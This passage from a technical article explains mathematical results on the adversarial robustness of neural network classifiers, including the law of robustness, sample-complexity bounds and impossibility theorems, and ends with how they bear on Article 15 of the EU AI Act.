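The first term on the right is close to σ², the noise is uncorrelated with g, and the last term cannot be negative. The total can therefore fall κ below σ² only if f is correlated with the noise. The average of z·f(x) must then be at least κ/4, allowing for sampling error. By isoperimetry, f(x) typically differs from its mean by only about L/√d, so for a fixed f the average of N products of noise and deviation is about L/√(Nd) in size. It reaches κ/8 with probability at most 2exp(−κ²Nd/(10⁴cL²)). The mean of f contributes the other κ/8 only if the noise has a large average, which is unlikely and doesn't depend on f. Counting functions then completes the proof as before.

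The factor d enters because a smooth function varies by only about L/√d. A function known only to be bounded by 1 can vary by about 1, and the same argument then requires only about N parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and, for bounded data and weights of moderate size, proves a lower bound of order √(N/P), with no factor of d.

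The bound in the original law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a sum of bumps, one around each point with the height of its label, can fit all the labels while L stays constant. This takes N(d + 1) parameters to store each point's position and label. At d = 3,072, first projecting the points onto a random 100-dimensional subspace reduces the count from 154 million to about 5 million. The projected points are 5.5 times closer together, so the bumps must be 5.5 times as steep, which matches the rate in the law.

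### What the law assumes

The law depends on noise in the data. Without noise, a smooth function with few parameters might be perfectly accurate, and no lower bound on model size could hold. The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches that level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

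The parameters must also have limited size, because one unlimited real number can encode a whole list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that, with high probability, fits at least three-quarters of up to 2^d/100 random labels. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^(3/2), whereas the law would require it to grow exponentially with d. But the parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d), which takes about 2^d bits to write down, so a computer that stores each parameter in 32 bits could not use this construction.

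Compressing a large network does not avoid the law. If only S of the P parameters are non-zero, the bound depends on S and only logarithmically on P. Each shared weight, as in a convolutional layer, counts as one parameter.

The data may be a mixture of k isoperimetric clusters if N is large enough compared with k. With the proven constants, ten clusters and 99% confidence require about 900,000 data points, even in the most favourable case. Peter (2026) made all the constants explicit in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* but did not try to optimise them. For 60,000 images with d = 784 and c = 1, Peter's basic theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. Applications to real networks therefore rely on the form of the law rather than its proven constants.

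### The two-layer conjecture

The universal law grew out of a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). The paper proposed that a two-layer network with k neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/k) to fit N generic data points, however large its weights are. This agrees with the universal law, since each neuron has about d weights. Fitting data the size of CIFAR-10 smoothly would take about 50,000 neurons, while fitting it at all takes about 16.

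They proved the conjecture when N is about d, and for polynomial activation functions of degree p when N is about d^p. They also proved a version in which an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant replaces the constant itself. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) points out that this doesn't help with the conjecture, because the upper bound can be large when the constant is small. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the case of bounded weights but left the case of arbitrary weights open.

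*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous activation function made of straight pieces. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a plane, where the slope jumps. Creases on different planes cannot cancel, except where the planes meet. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can jump by at most 2L. This limits the size of every crease even if the original weights are huge, which allowed Shmalo to count functions instead of weights.

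The argument fails for smooth activation functions because they have no creases. Two nearly identical smooth neurons with very large weights of opposite sign can add up to a function that changes slowly. For general activation functions, Shmalo proved the conjecture for one neuron when N is large compared with d, and for two or three neurons in a somewhat narrower range of d. The conjecture remains mostly open for larger widths, and whether the logarithm can be removed is also unknown. Shmalo also constructs a much wider ReLU network, with 2N neurons, that fits N well-separated points with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

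### Weaker concentration, weaker law

Peter's November 2026 extensions also cover models with several outputs, data from a Markov chain, and mixtures whose clusters concentrate to different degrees. The most relevant extension here replaces Gaussian-type tails with exponential ones, so that the law covers log-concave data. Peter's bound for such data is weaker by a factor of about √(log d) because it uses an older estimate from work on the KLS conjecture. The October 2026 proof of that conjecture removes this factor.

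A more serious restriction is that the theorem applies only if P, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61N, so it can't show that a smooth fit takes Nd parameters. Peter proved that some limit of this kind is necessary. For larger models, Bubeck and Sellke mention a weaker bound of order N√d/P. By that bound, a smooth fit to log-concave data takes about N√d parameters, so the extra factor at d = 3,072 is 55 instead of 3,072.

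*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) gives a version for classifiers in which the same factor appears, with the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary replacing the Lipschitz constant. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits N samples and is chosen from a class of e^P candidates, with P at least N, that distance is at most of order P/(N√d).

All these results give necessary conditions. Peter also cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simple kinds of network. One became robust once P reached about Nd, while the other, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, stayed fragile at every size.

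### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with published experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer directions, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values.

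| Images | N | Effective dimension | N times dimension | Robustly trained networks in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, assumed dimension | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million | 0.2 to 3 million parameters |
| MNIST, published estimates | 60,000 | just over 10 | just over 0.6 million | 0.2 to 3 million |
| ImageNet, assumed dimension | 14 million | about 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion |
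| ImageNet, published estimate | 14 million | about 40 | 0.6 billion | 0.1 to 1 billion |

Based on the third row, they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not yet exist simply because networks were 10 to 1,000 times too small. The shortage disappears in the fourth row, which uses an estimate of effective dimension that they also cite. They give a reason to prefer a larger estimate, since data confined to a small region concentrate as if they had more dimensions. But the conclusion for ImageNet still depends almost entirely on which effective dimension one chooses.

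The noise level is just as hard to estimate. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using the error rate of reasonably good models, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST, but few of those errors come from random labels. The experiments also measured robustness to ℓ∞ changes, while the law concerns Euclidean distance.

### A smooth fit is not a robust classifier

The sum of bumps fits every training label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it is useless as a classifier. A new random input is about 1.4 away from every training point, and at that distance every bump is zero, so the function outputs zero whatever the input's label.

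A function with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust at almost all inputs, because the constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, including places that hold almost no probability. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. Adding a narrow spike to a robust classifier at each noisy training point would make it fit the noise and give it a huge Lipschitz constant, but nearly all new inputs would be as safe as before. The law thus implies that a small model that memorises noise must be steep somewhere, but not necessarily near a typical input.

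Bubeck and Sellke say it is an open problem how training error, Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy on new data are related. *Does Order Matter* (2026) addresses this problem using the highest and lowest values that the network f takes within an attacker's reach of each input. As functions of the input, both have a Lipschitz constant no larger than that of f, so results about smooth functions can apply to the error under attack.

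### How many more examples robustness takes

In the earlier example with a thousand weak features, no classifier was both robust and highly accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which such a classifier exists, but finding it takes more examples. The model has two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation s of order d^(1/4).

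One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The example multiplied by its label gives a weight vector w = yx, and the classifier labels new inputs by the sign of their dot product with w. For d = 3,072, s = 4.8 and a θ whose coordinates are all ±1, a short calculation gives 99% accuracy. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by 0.5, accuracy falls to about 1%, whereas the ideal classifier, which uses θ as its weights, would still be right practically every time. The noise in w makes the sum of its absolute weights almost four times as large as that of θ, and the amount by which an ℓ∞ attack can change the dot product is proportional to that sum. Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise. By the same calculation, about 14 examples give 99% robust accuracy at d = 3,072, and about 48 do so at d = 150,528.

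Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging needs at most on the order of ε²√d examples for ℓ∞ changes of moderate size ε. They also proved that no other method can do much better. If the coordinates of θ are themselves standard normal and the number of examples is at most

$$N \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\ln d},$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is hardly better than a coin toss.

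The proof needs only one shift for each class. After N examples, the best estimate m of θ has coordinates of typical size √(N/(N + s²)), which is small when N is well below s². If all of them are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract y·m from an input with label y, which changes the class mean to y(θ − m). Given the training data, θ − m is as likely to point in any direction as in the opposite one, so the shifted input has the same distribution for both labels. The attacker needs to know the training data but not the classifier. The ln d appears because the largest of the d coordinates of m is up to about √(2 ln d) times the typical size.

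The logarithm and the constant weaken the bound at realistic sizes. With d = 150,528, s = 12.7 and ε = 0.5, this argument rules out robust learning from one example but not from two.

With a different distribution, robustness may not require extra data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more to withstand changes of ε. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robust accuracy too. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and rounding their pixels brought networks close to the best known robustness against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that MNIST is an unusually easy test.

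On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network under attack classified almost all training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, its test accuracy was about 87%. A shortage of training data would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't show how many images would be enough.

The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that, in the Gaussian model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give a robust classifier. The data vary far more along the line through the two class means than in any other direction, so unlabelled examples reveal that line. One label then shows which end of the line belongs to which class.

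### When a fixed architecture must fail

More data can also make robustness harder to achieve if the network stays the same size. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved this in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, using points that lie almost on a line. Along the first axis, the true labels alternate between 0 and 1 at ever shorter intervals. The second coordinate is a tiny value δ for points labelled 1 and zero for the others.

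A very small network can get every label right by reading the second coordinate alone. An attacker who sets that coordinate to zero removes the only cue the network uses. To be right without the cue, a network would have to follow the alternating labels along the line. A ReLU network whose hidden layers have n₁, n₂, … neurons can do that only for a limited number of alternations, of order (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯. If the training and test sets together have at least

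$$C\,\big[q\,(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots\big]^{3/2}$$

points, then with high probability every network of that size fails on at least q of them after a tiny change. The same change works for all q points and alters at most two coordinates. The failures are real errors, because the theorem compares the network's answer with the true label of the changed input. A larger network can follow the alternation itself and be both accurate and stable.

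The theorem covers adversarial training and every other method that keeps the architecture fixed, and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot cure instability. Their result is much narrower than that for several reasons:

- With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 32,000 points, ignoring the constant C. With ten such layers, it gives 10⁴⁵, far more than any data set contains.
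- The number of failures it guarantees grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the number of points, so their guaranteed share shrinks towards zero.
- The guarantee for the stable network is tiny. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 training points it covers changes of up to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Concentration of measure plays no part in this, since two input dimensions are enough.

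A second theorem in the same paper shows that, for any randomised training algorithm, there are training sets for which a suitable network exists but the algorithm fails to find one with probability arbitrarily close to one half. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can read the inputs to any desired precision, but never exactly. The algorithm cannot distinguish an extremely small second coordinate from zero using only a few digits, and this difference can determine whether a network of the given size can fit the labels. This obstacle does not arise for digital images, because they have a finite number of digits and an algorithm can read them exactly.

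### Two networks that no data can tell apart

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, found an example in which the architecture doesn't cause the lack of robustness. It uses a cube centred at the origin with sides of length 2/√d, so all 2^d corners lie on the unit sphere. The data distribution spreads half of its probability evenly over the corners, which have label 1. It places the other half, with label 0, elsewhere on the sphere, outside a cube that is larger by a factor of 1 + r.

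One network gives label 1 to every point in the original cube. It needs 2d neurons, one for each face. A second network of the same design uses a cube scaled up by a factor of 1 + r/2. Both classify every training and test point correctly, however many there are.

The first network is extremely unstable on the corners because they lie on its decision boundary. A random change keeps a corner inside the cube only if all d coordinates move inwards, which has probability 2^(−d). The second network tolerates every change shorter than r/(2√d). With r = 1 and d = 3,072, that is 0.9% of the input's length.

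The two networks have the same weights and differ only in their biases, the constants that set the position of each face. This difference can be arbitrarily small, but only because multiplying the weights and biases by a tiny number doesn't change any answer. Relative to their size, the biases of the two ReLU networks differ by r/2 at every scale, and the distance between the networks' boundaries stays the same. The same scaling shows why a small Lipschitz constant before the final threshold does not guarantee robustness, since a function can be almost flat and still change sign right next to an input.

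The construction places half of all data exactly on a boundary that the first network could have put elsewhere. It also assumes a loss that is zero for any correct answer, so training does not favour a boundary with some room around it. The usual loss functions favour wider margins, as the earlier work on two-layer networks showed. Random noise also rarely fools real networks, whereas in this example one random change to each corner would almost certainly expose the unstable network. The researchers accept that adversarial training could help, but warn that checking every possible change around each point takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions.

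Unlike in the 2021 theorem, adding neurons or layers does not remove the problem. Any network with at least 2d neurons in its first layer can represent both the stable and the unstable solution, and the data still do not favour the stable one.

Proving a network stable around every available data point can still leave unstable points undetected. Suppose someone has proved this stability for the second network, but j of the 2^d corners lie farther out, on its boundary. A new input will be one of those corners with probability j/2^(d+1). For j = 1 and d = 50, finding that corner by sampling would take around 2 × 10¹⁵ inputs. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimizing the risk requires certifying exponentially many data points.

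However, the failure in this example is as rare as it is hard to find. If a certificate holds for 10,000 independent test inputs, with 99% confidence it fails for at most 0.05% of future inputs from the same distribution, in any dimension. Methods such as randomised smoothing can supply such certificates, but they can't guarantee that failures never occur or that future inputs will follow the same distribution. The 2023 theorem also covers distributions on which the second network is accurate but as unstable as the first.

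Computation time is another constraint. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites several proofs that learning a robust model, or even verifying that a given model is robust, can be computationally hard.

### What a law can require

Some of these mathematicians have drawn conclusions for regulation. In 2021, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić suggested that current techniques might be illegal in some sectors under the European Union's planned rules. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) wrote that the draft EU AI Act and a British policy paper both call for robustness, but that such goals are mathematically unachievable in "a well-defined sense". Higham asked for rules that define their terms in enough detail. In a more recent survey, Bastounis and colleagues make the milder claim that "generically-worded, unquantified" rules on reliability must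 take the inevitability results into account.

The survey illustrates this with a requirement that high-risk systems be resilient to third parties who exploit their vulnerabilities. It describes the EU AI Act as in force but quotes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Article 15 of the final Act, from 2024, keeps almost the same sentence but qualifies it. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples.

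The survey is right that the article gives no numbers for how large a change a system must withstand, or on what share of inputs. It also doesn't require a system to have no adversarial examples, so the theorems don't make compliance impossible. Detecting and resolving errors after deployment counts towards compliance, so correctors can help a system comply. Tyukin (2023), in *The challenge of AI errors*, proposed accepting that errors are inevitable and correcting them in use.

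The Act does not set numerical levels of robustness. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and Article 13 requires providers to state the level of robustness for which they have tested a system. Such a statement would be checkable only if it gave the distribution of inputs, the distance measure and size of the changes, the share of inputs that remain correct, and the confidence in that share. The certified result for ImageNet from the section on random noise, 71% accuracy for Euclidean changes of up to 0.5, includes much of this information.
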